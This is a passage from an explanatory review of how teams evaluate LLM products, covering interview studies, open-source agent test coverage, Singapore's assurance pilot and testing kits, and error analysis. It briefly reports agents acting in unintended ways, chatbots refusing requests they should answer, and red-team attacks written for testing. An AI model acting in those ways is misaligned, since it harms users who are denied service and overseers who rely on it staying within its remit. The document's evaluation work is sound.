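In the 2025 interviews, 11 of the 19 practitioners were trying to make their informal tests repeatable, but most had not got as far as they wanted. Six documented their methods for later use. One had built a set of correct answers with rating guidelines for evaluators, and another's team wrote cards that defined each metric in the same way for every product. These steps resemble those in QUEST. However, one participant reported that some teams "launch without evaluating". Van der Maden and colleagues describe most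 teams as between ad hoc checks and a settled procedure, and practitioners' doubts about published frameworks are part of the reason.

### Tests in public code

Researchers can count the tests in open-source projects, and don't have to rely on interviewees, who may forget what they do or make it sound better than it is. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* that benchmarks show whether an agent completes its tasks, but little is known about how developers verify its inner workings as they build it. The tests can help to answer that question.

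*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agents. Each had at least 100 stars on GitHub, where developers share code and star projects they like. The reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests, and recorded the kinds of test they found.

| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
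| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or deliberate attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests with malicious instructions or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

Conventional tests check ordinary code, such as whether a file operation returns the right result, while evaluations check the agent's choices. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has evaluations that check whether it picks the right tools for a task. For the leave agent, a conventional test would confirm that the booking function saves the right dates, and an evaluation would check that the agent looks up the employee's balance before calling it.

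About half the projects therefore had tests that might resemble what evaluation frameworks prescribe. The true share is probably smaller, because the category also includes staged attacks that produce no score for answer quality. Dai and colleagues grouped the tests by kind, not by software library, so the table doesn't show how many projects ran DeepEval or Ragas.

A project can also have tests that miss most of its code. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined this more closely in ten large agents with at least 10,000 stars each, concentrating on the code that handles the language model's output. Suppose an employee asks the leave agent for the first week of July and the model writes a booking request. Ordinary code then reads the dates from that request, checks that they make sense and sends them to the HR system. A mistake in that code can ruin the booking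 even when the model's request is correct.

On average, the existing tests ran 44% of the lines in such code and 41% of its branches, the alternative paths the program can take at each decision. Coverage varied widely between projects. The tests ran 93% of the lines in Kimi Code, a coding assistant, but only 5% in RD-Agent, which automates research and development.

A test can run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it. Xiong and colleagues therefore planted small faults in the code, which might, for example, change "more than" to "less than", and counted how many made a test fail. On average, the tests caught 34% of these faults. They also built a program that writes additional tests, which found 122 bugs in the agents' current versions. Of these, 88 were new, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted.

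The paper argues that developers particularly neglect code that depends on the model, but its averages only partly support this. On average, tests covered 49% of lines and 37% of branches in a whole project, so model-dependent code was slightly less tested than the rest by lines and slightly better tested by branches. The stronger finding is that the tests miss much of the code in these agents, whether or not it depends on the model. Coverage may be even lower in other agents, because the researchers included only projects with a working set of tests.

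This kind of testing differs from the evaluation that QUEST or Ragas prescribes. Tests could cover every line of the leave assistant's code and still not show whether the assistant tells employees the right deadline. A team could also evaluate thousands of replies without discovering that the code mishandles a booking that runs into the new year.

Public code leaves out much of what the interviews describe. A code repository wouldn't show the designer's spreadsheet of marks, the lawyers' comments, the workshops or the meetings about what to measure. A company may keep its test questions private because they contain customers' data, or run its evaluations on a commercial service. Most importantly, the agents that companies sell or use internally are usually proprietary, so researchers can't read their code.

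Researchers can also overestimate how much teams evaluate when they rely on reading code. A developer may have added an evaluation script two years ago and never run it again. Researchers can't tell from the script whether anybody looked at the score or delayed a release because of it. Dai and colleagues therefore treat their counts as evidence only that a test exists, not that it works once people use the agent.

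The kind of product also affects how easy evaluation is. Of their 157 projects, 72 were coding assistants or other agents for software work, which are unusually easy to check because a program can run the code they write and test whether it works. Pan and colleagues found that most of the agents in their in-depth cases lacked any such fast automatic signal. One, which handled insurance claims, got feedback only when money was lost or a patient's approval came late. A leave assistant is closer to the insurance agent, since an employee may not discover a wrong deadline until March. The rate of evaluation among open-source coding agents is therefore a poor guide to what the leave assistant's developers are likely to do.

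### The adoption figures by kind of use

The main figures measure activities that frameworks involve, not how many teams use a particular framework. Evidence about named frameworks is the most limited and comes only from the interviews.

| Study | Date | Sample | Finding | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* | 2022 | 18 interviews and 61 survey responses, mostly from academics | 54% favored using as many metrics as possible; 71% trusted manual inspection more than automated methods | Running |
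| Nahar and colleagues | 2024 | 26 interviews and 332 survey responses at Microsoft, 182 of them directed to the part on language models | 50.6% had tried LLM judges; 15.4% had adopted the company's frameworks for them | Running |
| Nahar and colleagues | 2024 | The same survey | 33.8% had written clear rubrics; 29.6% had scheduled automatic evaluations | Following |
| Van der Maden and colleagues | February to May 2025 | 19 interviews | QUEST, Ragas and DeepEval missing from the listed examples | Naming |
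| Van der Maden and colleagues | February to May 2025 | The same interviews | Three used LLM judges; none reported running a full benchmark suite on a product | Running |
| Pan and colleagues, survey | July to October 2025 | 31 answers about deployed agents | 74% had human checks, 52% model-based checks and 42% rule-based checks | Running, mixed with supervision |
| Pan and colleagues, case studies | April to November 2025 | 20 deployed agents | 15 had no test set | Following |
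| Dai and colleagues | 2026 | 157 open-source agents | 49.7% had evaluations, benchmarks or deliberate attacks | Running, if developers still use the tests |
| Xiong and colleagues | 2026 | 10 large open-source agents | Tests ran 44% of the lines that depend on the model's output | None directly; tests of the surrounding code |

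## Why product teams build their own evaluations

Practitioners who don't use the published frameworks usually still evaluate their products, with test questions, spreadsheets and rating forms they made themselves. Some of the reasons they give researchers explain why a team would build its own evaluation, but others explain only why it evaluates so little.

### Tests that don't fit the product

A public benchmark tests general knowledge or skill, but the leave assistant has to answer from one company's handbook. A software engineer working on process automation told van der Maden and colleagues that such benchmarks were "bordering on useless" for his purposes.

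The right test can also differ between customers. In their in-depth study of deployed agents, Pan and colleagues found that some makers customized their agents for each client, which ruled out a standard benchmark. If the leave assistant's developers sold it to 40 companies, "Can I carry unused leave into next year?" could have 40 different correct answers.

Some qualities have no suitable ready-made test. Van der Maden and colleagues cite the team behind Google's NotebookLM, which wanted to know whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining. Yes-or-no ratings and Likert scales proved inadequate, and one team member remarked that humor depends heavily on context. Google has plenty of money and expertise, so a lack of resources doesn't explain the difficulty.

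Poor fit is a good reason to write new test questions, but a weaker reason to invent a new method. Each of the 40 companies would need its own set of expected answers, but the developers could apply one definition of groundedness to all of them and measure the raters' agreement the same way.

### Frameworks that nobody has tried in products

A researcher who worked on filtering media content looked for guidance and found frameworks that were "all academic and none of them have been tested in product". She couldn't tell which was best, so her team built its own tools. Another practitioner saw no systematic way to choose between methods, and a third said his team had searched for a good one and fallen back on a "vibe".

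The complaint is largely fair for QUEST, ConSiDERS and SPHERE, which offered little or no evidence that they help product teams. But homemade evaluations have rarely been tested either. A team that replaces QUEST with its own spreadsheet gets questions that suit its product, but no more evidence that the scores are valid. Van der Maden and colleagues report that teams that built their own tools also lacked confidence in them.

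Academic origins can't be the whole explanation, because few of the Microsoft employees Nahar and colleagues surveyed had adopted even the company's own frameworks for LLM judges.

### Time, experts and confidential data

The same researcher said that the "cost of learning" a new evaluation platform often outweighs the benefit. Teams prefer spreadsheets at first because they don't have to learn a new tool. But van der Maden and colleagues warn that these spreadsheets become impossible to maintain as a product grows.

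Expert labels cost more than software. Three of the 19 interviewees found specialists expensive to recruit, and one said that colleagues who rated outputs instead found the work boring and slow. An outside framework doesn't remove this cost, and meeting QUEST's clinical minimum would take far more expert time than an afternoon of vibe checks.

Confidential data can rule out a tool. One practitioner in Harvey, Sheng and colleagues' *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) had agreed not to disclose customers' data, which made public tools a security problem, especially closed-source ones. Running a language model in-house avoids this problem, but a data scientist told van der Maden and colleagues that no municipality had the hardware for it. A team that can neither share its data nor host a model can't use even a good LLM judge on real conversations.

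### Agreement, records and resources

Even a free framework that fits well needs people inside the company to support it. A practitioner responsible for governance at a large software company said that getting evaluation taken seriously was "95% communication". She also wanted a record of why the team had chosen each measurement, so that the next project wouldn't start from nothing, but found that colleagues weren't used to documenting things.

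A designer of voice systems for vehicles said that early projects compete for money with other ideas in the company, so teams have to make the best possible case for their own project, and user studies matter only as far as they advance it. A team under that pressure has a reason to choose tests its product will pass, and would find a framework that requires it to set criteria in advance inconvenient. Another practitioner tried to join projects while colleagues were still working out the idea, because otherwise they treated safety as something to add at the very end.

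Van der Maden and colleagues point out that such work is common to complex technology, not just language models. Teams also have to do it whichever evaluation method they use. The leave assistant's developers would have to persuade HR to lend them two officers whether they used QUEST or their own rating form. These obstacles therefore explain why evaluations are missing or late better than they explain why teams prefer to build their own.

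### Why published tests for stereotyping went unused

Harvey and colleagues studied *representational harms*, for which researchers had already published many measurement instruments. These harms occur when a system portrays a social group unfavorably, demeans it or fails to recognize that it exists. Stereotyping is the best-known example. The instruments include datasets, metrics, software and instructions for raters.

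Twelve people who evaluated systems built on language models gave one-hour interviews between June and August 2024. Six worked at big technology companies, three at AI startups, two at other large companies and one at a nonprofit. They knew of many evaluation instruments, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but no more than two of them used any given one. Five couldn't find a public instrument that was useful enough, and ten had made their own from private data.

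The paper identifies the participants who mentioned each obstacle, which gives the following counts.

| Obstacle | Participants (of 12) | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument lacks a clear definition of the concept | 7 | Validity |
| It doesn't really measure the concept | 6 | Validity |
| Some examples have the wrong labels | 6 | Validity |
| The model may have seen the data in training | 6 | Validity |
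| It isn't specific enough to the product and its setting | 12 | Fit |
| People can't tell what a score means | 6 | Interpretation |
| People can't act on the score | 6 | Action |
| Security rules or data licenses prevent its use | 3 | Practical |
| Staff have no time to look for existing instruments | 2 | Institutional |
| It doesn't match the company's process | 1 | Institutional |
| The company offers little incentive to measure these harms | 4 | Institutional |

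One participant examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate speech detection systems and found that many of the samples contained words about gender but had nothing to do with bias, so the dataset was not a valid test of what it was meant to measure. Another participant needed tests for situations that arise at work, which ordinary chat conversations didn't cover. Even a valid test of casual chat may not suit an office assistant.

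Institutional obstacles can stop people from using even a good evaluation. One participant's company wanted a short list of cases that must never fail, as in ordinary software testing, but the participant couldn't tell which 30 cases to take from a large benchmark. Other participants found it quicker to write a test than to search for one.

No participant reported rejecting an instrument for being unreliable, although researchers have documented unstable results from many. Harvey and colleagues suspect that participants had already rejected these instruments for other reasons. Cost and speed mattered mainly for checks on live conversations, where two participants avoided some instruments because they were too slow or exceeded limits on the amount of text.

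Participants had similar trouble with tests for disinformation, translation quality and whether a text is legal, but not with tests for things anyone can observe directly, such as whether a system outputs phone numbers. The leave assistant's developers could borrow a check for phone numbers with little worry, but not one for "helpfulness".

The study can't show how common these obstacles are. The researchers sent cold emails to 73 people and got one interview, partly because many potential participants had signed confidentiality agreements. They believe their sample leans toward people who had run into difficulties. They also prompted participants with a list of seven desirable properties, including validity and reliability, and the answers fit the list, as one would expect. Hanna Wallach, who led the work on the four-level scheme, co-wrote the study, so it is not independent support for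 her view that missing definitions are a central problem.

Harvey and colleagues want designers to publish their definitions, evidence of validity and typical scores, and to explain what a score of 0.3 or 0.8 means. They also want instruments to come in separate, modifiable parts, so that a team can put in its own data and run the test on its own machines. That might have solved the problem of the customers' confidential data, but it would not help the four participants whose companies gave them little reason to measure these harms.

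### The dispute over informal judgment

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that four structural factors make vibe checks and similar methods a necessary adaptation to language models.

1. Model providers build for general use, but each product needs reliability in a particular setting. Most teams can't retrain the model, and a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that it will do their task well.
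2. Replies vary from run to run, and users can reasonably disagree about which reply is good. Teams have to create test data from nothing and renegotiate what counts as success.
3. Familiar numbers no longer lead to familiar actions. In older machine learning, an alert that the incoming data had changed told a team to retrain its model. A low score for a chatbot has no such standard remedy.
4. New evaluation platforms keep appearing, and learning them takes more time than teams think they are worth.

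They conclude that researchers should help teams make their present habits more systematic instead of writing new frameworks that practitioners will probably abandon. Their field, the study of how people interact with computers, already has suitable methods, such as watching people use a product at work, involving users in its design, and running quick, inexpensive usability tests. The field did something similar for earlier chatbots and voice assistants, turning trial and error into a more orderly way of designing conversations.

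*Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* and the Microsoft study by Nahar and colleagues treat the same habits as a problem to solve. Measurement theorists such as Wallach think the problem starts earlier, with concepts that nobody has defined.

The four factors give informal judgment less support than van der Maden and colleagues suggest. The first is a reason for a team to write its own tests, which can be as formal as any benchmark. For example, the leave assistant's developers can take 200 questions from employees' emails and have HR write the answers. The third supports interviews and observation, but a well-planned interview study is more formal than a vibe check. The fourth may be temporary, since tools such as EvalAgent now write much of an evaluation for the developer.

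The second factor partly counts against informal checks. One interviewee described outputs that worked "two times in five". A developer who tries such a system once has a 40% chance of seeing it work, and may conclude that it is reliable. Developers therefore need to run the system more times. They also need to ask more users, because users disagree. The same interviewee's team saw nothing wrong with its chatbot's manner until a young Black woman tried it and found it patronizing.

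The evidence is limited because it comes from nineteen people describing their own work. The researchers didn't observe them or compare their products with those of teams that evaluate differently, so the interviews can't show that informal judgment catches more mistakes, or even that it catches enough. People might keep testing by hand because it works, or because they have nothing better. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that calling the difficulties fundamental rather than transitional reflects their own perspective. They attribute the difficulties to the fixed nature of the technology in one passage and to its current state in another.

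Their opponents also need more evidence. Manual testing is only worth reducing if automatic checks catch the same mistakes, and a survey of how much manual testing people do can't establish that. The theorists have to show that stricter definitions change what a team does. For example, more of the leave assistant's replies would fail the "according to" test of groundedness than would fail a looser one. This would protect employees from wrong answers only if the assistant fell below the launch threshold and the company then held it back. Harvey and colleagues didn't follow any team that adopted a better-defined instrument. Five of their participants gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to reduce, and a more precise score wouldn't necessarily have changed their minds.

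Researchers could compare informal evaluation with frameworks directly by having several teams evaluate the same product, some informally and some with a framework. They could then count how many of the faults that users later reported each team had found, and how many hours it took.

So far, the best-supported use of informal judgment is discovering what to test. Shankar and colleagues watched people revise their criteria while grading outputs, and a definition written in advance would not have removed the need for those revisions. Teams have much less reason to rely on impressions when deciding whether a product is good enough to launch. Van der Maden and colleagues are also closer to the theorists than the rhetoric on both sides suggests, because they want teams to turn impressions into explicit criteria, which is most of what the theorists mean by a definition. The two sides disagree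 mainly about whether researchers should supply more instruments.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began a pilot to bring outside methods into real products by matching organizations with specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes 17 applications and 16 testing firms. One of the firms, Ragas, gave advice but did not test an application itself.

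The testers had to come from outside the organization and examine the whole application. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them in a trial version or for selected users. They included a chatbot for visitors to Changi Airport, a system that summarizes medical reports at Changi General Hospital, and an internal question-and-answer chatbot at the bank UOB, similar to the leave assistant. The most common concern was inaccuracy, listed for 15 applications, followed by breaches of sector rules and unsafe content.

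Teams chose what to test in two ways. Three pairs, one of them the consultancy PwC and the bank Standard Chartered, started from a broad framework of AI risks and rated how much each risk mattered for the product. Two other pairs, both testing public chatbots, started from what the organization and its users cared about and did not use a framework at first. AI Verify Foundation found that the second approach was often faster, but the first was more reassuring where regulators were involved.

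Testers had to adapt almost everything after that. Only five of the 17 tests used standard benchmarks, mostly for general risks such as toxic content or insecure code. Testers didn't use them to check accuracy against an organization's own documents. Ten tests used simulated situations, and nine used data made for the application. For a customer-service chatbot in Malaysia, the firm AIDX wrote attacks based on the country's religious, racial and cultural sensitivities. For the airport, one measure was the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered.

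Standard metrics also needed expert input. A common score for summaries weights every claim in the source equally, but a colonoscopy summary that gets the number of polyps wrong may be worthless however well it covers the rest. The hospital's tester, Softserve, therefore compared the extracted facts with a doctor's version and checked the recommended follow-up against a fixed decision tree from the medical guidelines. The hospital's existing records also needed new labels before software could use them.

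Thirteen of the 17 pairs struggled to find or make test data, and five ran into confidentiality, privacy or security limits. Many needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most used a few hundred test cases. LLM judges and human reviewers each took part in 13 or 14 of the tests (the report's text and table differ by one).

The pilot weakens the complaint that nobody has tried these methods in products. It doesn't show that the methods improved the products, because IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results. The participants were willing to let outsiders test their products, the testers sell testing, and one of the organizers' aims was to build a market for it. No one compared the outside tests with the organizations' own.

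### The testing starter kit

IMDA used the lessons in its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). It consulted on a draft in 2025, received feedback from more than 60 companies and published version 1.0 in January 2026. The draft covered invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts, and the final version added bias in decisions.

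A team identifies the relevant risks and sets its thresholds, then tests the application's outputs and components and analyzes the results. IMDA rejects a universal pass mark, since a medical diagnosis system needs more accuracy than one that answers general customer questions. It recommends public benchmarks only where they match the product's setting. It names no benchmarks for data leaks or bias in decisions, because too much depends on the application. The leave assistant's team would get a procedure from the kit but still have to write the questions about leave. This approach fits the evaluation to the product better than a fixed test could.

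The advice on how many prompts to test is weaker. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one, with more effort where the risk is higher. But even if the assistant answered 50 out of 50 questions about parental leave correctly, its true error rate could still be nearly 6%, well above the break-even rate of 1.2% in the earlier example.

The kit also repeats a mistake from the pilot report, where the co-founder of a testing firm wrote that catching a failure that happens 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 10,000 prompts. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 prompts is only

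$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. A framework based on experience with real products can evidently still contain errors that a statistician would notice, so practitioners and theorists need each other here.

Singapore opened a permanent successor to the pilot on July 7, 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* asks participants to start from the kit, finish testing within three months and submit a case study for publication. By May 2026 the total had reached 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total apparently includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. Changi General Hospital returned with a different application and tester, a small sign that it had found the first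 test worthwhile.

On October 14, 2026, IMDA released a second kit, this one for AI agents. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step method that includes identifying risks, designing tests and analyzing results. Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026) reports that the kit followed accounts of agents acting in unintended ways, and that it covers the tools an agent uses, the data it opens and the decisions it makes. If the leave assistant could book leave, its developers would have to check that it opened only the record of the employee making the request. They could also hire a testing firm to check. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA introduced an accreditation scheme for such firms on the day it released the kit.

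## From a poor result to a change in the product

A testing firm could report that the leave assistant gets half its test questions wrong, and the developers might still not know what to change. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the *results-actionability gap*, meaning that a team has evaluation results but can't turn them into improvements. They identified it in 17 of their 19 interviews, more than any other difficulty they recorded.

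### Vague feedback and scores with many possible causes

Some results are too vague to act on. When a tester called one team's chatbot patronizing, the developers couldn't tell from the remark whether to change its tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. Asking for examples helps. A researcher who worked on an educational platform wanted evaluations to identify which moment was poor and why, which he found more useful than a number. Suppose an employee finds the leave assistant patronizing. The developers ask her to mark the offending sentences, and she underlines "Don't worry, leave rules can be confusing!" each time it appears. They can then look for the instruction to reassure people, remove it, and show her and a few colleagues replies from before and after the change.

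Other results are precise but have many possible causes. A designer of municipal services said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is hard to improve if nobody knows what caused it. The cause may be the wording of the prompt, the model, the temperature, the search settings or several of these at once. One data scientist described faults that came from "the combination of these six things". A team could trace these faults only by developing a separate set of tests.

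The practitioner whose colleagues had settled on groundedness asked them what they would do about a score of 0.5. On a metric like the one in Ragas, that would mean the documents supported only half of the system's claims. The best answer was that they would monitor the score for trends. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered. She concluded that they were collecting data without a plan and might ignore any result they disliked.

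Van der Maden and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the difficulty of tracing a result to its cause, but this team also hadn't decided whether to withdraw the product, and even a complete explanation of the unsupported claims wouldn't have settled that. Another interviewee said that when evaluators report problems late in development, colleagues launch anyway and promise to deal with the problems afterwards. The product then keeps known faults that nobody will pay to fix, and better diagnosis can't help with that. A team can avoid some of this by writing down, next to each threshold, who will act if the system misses it and what they will do.

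The paper presents the gap as a new finding. But some of the practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed had the same trouble with published tests for stereotyping, so the difficulty is at least not limited to these 19 people.

### Finding the part at fault

Developers can often narrow down a cause by replacing one part of the system with a perfect substitute and running the test again.

Suppose the leave assistant answers 100 of 200 test questions correctly, or 50%. For each question, an HR officer finds the passage that contains the answer, and the developers put it into the prompt by hand, bypassing the search. The assistant now answers 160 questions correctly, or 80%. Better retrieval could raise accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and the remaining 40 errors have some other cause.

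The real gain from a better search will probably be smaller, because no search finds the right passage every time. The handmade prompts also contained only the right passage, whereas the search returns several, so some of the 30 points may come from removing passages that misled the model. To separate these causes, the developers can look up what the search returned for each of the 60 questions that the assistant now gets right, then read the assistant's replies to the 40 it still gets wrong.

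| What the developers find | Questions | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| *Correct once the right passage was supplied* | *60* | |
| The document collection lacked the current rule | 15 | Add the missing policy notes |
| The collection had the rule, but the search missed it | 30 | Teach the search that "holiday" means "annual leave" |
| The search returned both this year's rule and last year's | 15 | Remove the old handbook |
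| *Still wrong with the right passage* | *40* | |
| The model misapplied the rule, often for part-time staff | 16 | Have ordinary code do the calculation |
| The reply broke a standing instruction, such as passing on pay disputes | 10 | Rewrite the instruction and add examples |
| The answer depended on the employee's contract | 8 | Have the assistant ask about it |
| The expected answer in the test set was out of date | 6 | Correct the test set |

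A developer who knew only that "retrieval is the problem" might spend a month improving the search, which would address half of the 60 questions. Removing the old handbook takes a few minutes and could fix 15. The last six mistakes require no change to the product.

*AI Evals*, a guide by the consultant Hamel Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar, also recommends testing retrieval before testing how the model uses the results. It suggests metrics such as recall@k, the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first $k$ search results. This metric would expose the 30 questions for which the search missed the rule, but not the 15 for which it returned both handbooks, because the right passage was among the results. It could also miss the 15 rules absent from the collection if the developers had compiled their list of relevant documents from that collection.

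Amershi and others, whom Van der Maden and colleagues cite, found that improving one part of a machine-learning product can cause new errors elsewhere. If the improved search returns longer passages, for instance, the model may start leaving out the March 31 deadline. The developers should therefore rerun all 200 questions after each repair, including the 100 that the assistant originally got right.

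### Error analysis

A test set can reveal only the failures that its questions provoke. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes how to find others by reading what the system has done.

The team first collects *traces*. A trace is the full record of a run, from the employee's question to the final reply, including the passages the search returned and any actions the system took. Someone who knows the subject, such as an HR officer, reads the traces and describes what went wrong in their own words. The notes might say "gave last year's limit", "never asked if part-time" or "told him to contact HR but gave no address". The missing address may not be the model's fault, but *AI Evals* recommends noting such problems anyway, since they make the product less useful. It also advises against looking for causes at this stage, so that the reviewer can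 get through more traces. When one mistake leads to others, the reviewer can start by noting only the first, because fixing it may remove the rest.

The team then sorts the notes by type of failure and counts each type. Suppose 100 traces contain 24 outdated rules, 11 replies that ignored an employee's part-time contract, and 9 referrals to HR without contact details. The developers can fix the referrals by adding HR's address to the instructions, without measuring anything. For the outdated rules, they can remove the old handbook and have ordinary code check the date of every passage. If the assistant still ignores part-time contracts after they tell it to ask about them, they may build an LLM judge for that failure. Husain and Shankar reserve judges for such persistent problems, partly because they recommend labeling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure a judge has to detect.

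Most frameworks start from qualities such as groundedness and then look for failures. Husain and Shankar reverse this order. They consider general scores for "helpfulness" or "coherence" nearly useless as measures of quality, but accept them for choosing which traces to read. The team that had no plan for a groundedness score of 0.5 could use its scores this way, sorting its replies by score and reading the 30 lowest. If most of those replies followed a failed search, the developers would work on the search first. If the judge had counted greetings as unsupported claims, they would correct the judge.

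The September 2026 version of the method gives part of the work to an AI agent. A person first reads at least 30 traces without help, because an agent's early guesses could influence what they notice. The agent then searches the other traces for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. They continue until they stop finding new types of failure, usually after about 100 traces.

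Husain and Shankar recommend a varied set of traces, so unusual conversations may be overrepresented. Finding 24 outdated rules in 100 such traces doesn't mean that 24% of employees receive one. *AI Evals* recommends including some random traces in every batch, and a team that wants to know how common a failure is should count only those. Noting only the first mistake in a trace also leaves out later ones. An HR officer who stops at the outdated handbook may not notice that the model then miscalculated the part-time allowance, and the developers will find out only after they have repaired the search.

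Husain and Shankar prefer to have one expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", make the final judgments. Researchers often use more than one. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), which examined programs that fix reported software bugs, drew its first categories from 50 traces and then had two people independently classify every case. Researchers need this precaution because others will rely on their categories. A product team mainly needs a list of repairs, which one reader can produce faster, but the list will miss whatever that reader overlooks. The leave assistant's team could have a second HR officer read 20 of the same traces before it spends a month on repairs.

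### How much evidence supports error analysis

Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, describes how the method worked for his client Nurture Boss, which makes an assistant for the apartment industry. The team wrote notes on the assistant's conversations in a spreadsheet, used a language model to propose categories, and counted the failures. Three types accounted for more than 60% of them: awkward or forgetful conversation, failure to hand people over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling. The assistant often got dates wrong when users wrote things like "two weeks from now". The developers built tests for this failure and then raised the success rate on such dates from 33% to 95%.

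Such a large rise is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the team used only 20 test cases. But the article doesn't show that users' own requests succeeded 95% of the time afterwards, and developers who work on particular test cases can improve a system's results on those more than on new ones. The article also doesn't compare Nurture Boss with a similar team that skipped error analysis. A developer might have found such a frequent failure from complaints, without error analysis.

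Husain chose this case from his own consulting work, and he and Shankar sell a course on evaluation, so they have an interest in the method's success. They themselves call their advice "sharp opinions". Parts of it have independent support. Reading material, writing open notes and grouping them is an established technique in social research, and many of the practitioners interviewed in 2025 had used a similar process to work out what to assess. None of this measures how much faster a product improves when its developers read traces.

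The time required is also uncertain. *AI Evals* suggests spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change, or 36 to 90 seconds each. That may be enough to spot a rude reply, but an HR officer checking a parental leave entitlement against the handbook will need longer. The guide also reports that its authors' projects spent 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation, which is more than most managers would expect.

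### Planning for failures and keeping a record

To close the gap, Van der Maden and colleagues recommend that a team plan the evaluation together with the product, keep a record of what it observes, and change one thing at a time.

For planning, they suggest asking three questions about each part of the system: how it is most likely to fail, how the team would detect the failure, and what the team could adjust. The leave assistant's developers might answer as follows.

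| Part | Likely failure | How to detect it | What to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Returns last year's handbook | Code checks the date of each passage | The document collection |
| Model | Gives part-time staff the full-time allowance | An HR officer reviews replies to part-time staff | The calculation, or the model itself |
| Standing instructions | Let the assistant try to settle a pay dispute | A test set of 50 disputes | Their wording and examples |

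The team without a plan for its groundedness score had nothing to put in the last column. A developer who can't fill in that column for a measurement should ask why their team is collecting that measurement.

A more thorough option is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety-engineering method that one of the interviewed data scientists used to derive requirements from hazards. A failed test then shows which requirement was broken, but not which part of the system was at fault. For example, if the assistant must always give the current deadline for carrying over leave, either the search or the model can cause it to break that requirement.

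In the full method, analysts draw a diagram of which parts of a system control which others and what information each receives. They then ask how each control action could cause harm if it doesn't happen, happens when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, stops too soon or goes on too long. For example, an agent that books leave controls when a request is submitted, and submitting it before checking the employee's leave balance would be harmful. The analysts then ask what could lead to this. The HR system might respond slowly, and the agent might treat the missing balance as permission. The team then has a hazard, a test for it and a suspected cause before any employee has used the agent.

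*AI Evals* takes nearly the opposite view of early planning. It advises against writing evaluators before building features, because nobody can foresee all the ways a language model will fail, and teams may waste effort on imagined errors. It makes an exception for rules that are clear from the start, such as never mentioning competitors. A team can combine the two views by planning tests for failures that anyone in HR could predict, such as a wrong date that makes employees lose leave. Reading traces is a better way to find problems that few people would predict, such as a reassuring sentence that annoys someone.

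The second strategy is to keep a record, so that colleagues can test each impression. Van der Maden and colleagues describe teams that kept shared logs and met for half an hour each week to update their criteria. The teams also asked experts to explain why an output was wrong instead of just marking it wrong. An entry in the leave assistant's log might read: "March 3. Two part-time employees got the full-time limit. Possible cause: the table of part-time allowances doesn't survive conversion to text. Test: paste the table in by hand." Even months later, a developer can act on that entry far more easily than on a falling score. One interviewee's team reported that such records had saved it weeks of work.

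The paper draws these strategies partly from "successful teams" but doesn't measure success. The three interviewees it cites most often as models for the strategies also appear among its examples of the gap. The data scientist who used STPA complained that nobody would fix known issues. The practitioner who had his evaluation tools ready early asked how to use the results in decisions. The researcher who carefully recorded his impressions said it was sometimes easier to start over. They may have adopted the strategies because of these difficulties, and doing so may have helped, but the interviews don't show that it closed the gap.

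### Changing one thing at a time

When an evaluation goes badly, developers may rewrite the prompt, switch models and adjust the search all at once. If the score then rises by ten points, they can't tell which changes helped or whether any did harm. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend making one change at a time, measuring its effect, recording the date and the result, and deciding whether to keep the change.

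This advice fits poorly with their own account of the problem, that the parts of these systems interact unpredictably, because testing one change at a time can miss an improvement that requires two. Suppose the leave assistant's developers are deciding whether to have the search return ten passages instead of three, and whether to add the instruction "if the passages give different versions of a rule, use the most recent". They test all four combinations.

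| | Old instructions | New instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Three passages | 50% | 51% |
| Ten passages | 48% | 66% |

With three passages, the current rule is often missing, so the new instruction has nothing to work on. With ten passages but no instruction, the model has the current rule but confuses it with older ones. Only the two changes together solve the problem. If $y_{ab}$ is the score with change $a$ and change $b$ either made (1) or not (0), the size of the interaction is

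$$(y_{11} - y_{10}) - (y_{01} - y_{00}) = (66 - 48) - (51 - 50) = 17 \text{ points},$$

where the first change is the number of passages and the second is the instruction. In other words, the instruction is worth 18 points with ten passages and one point with three.

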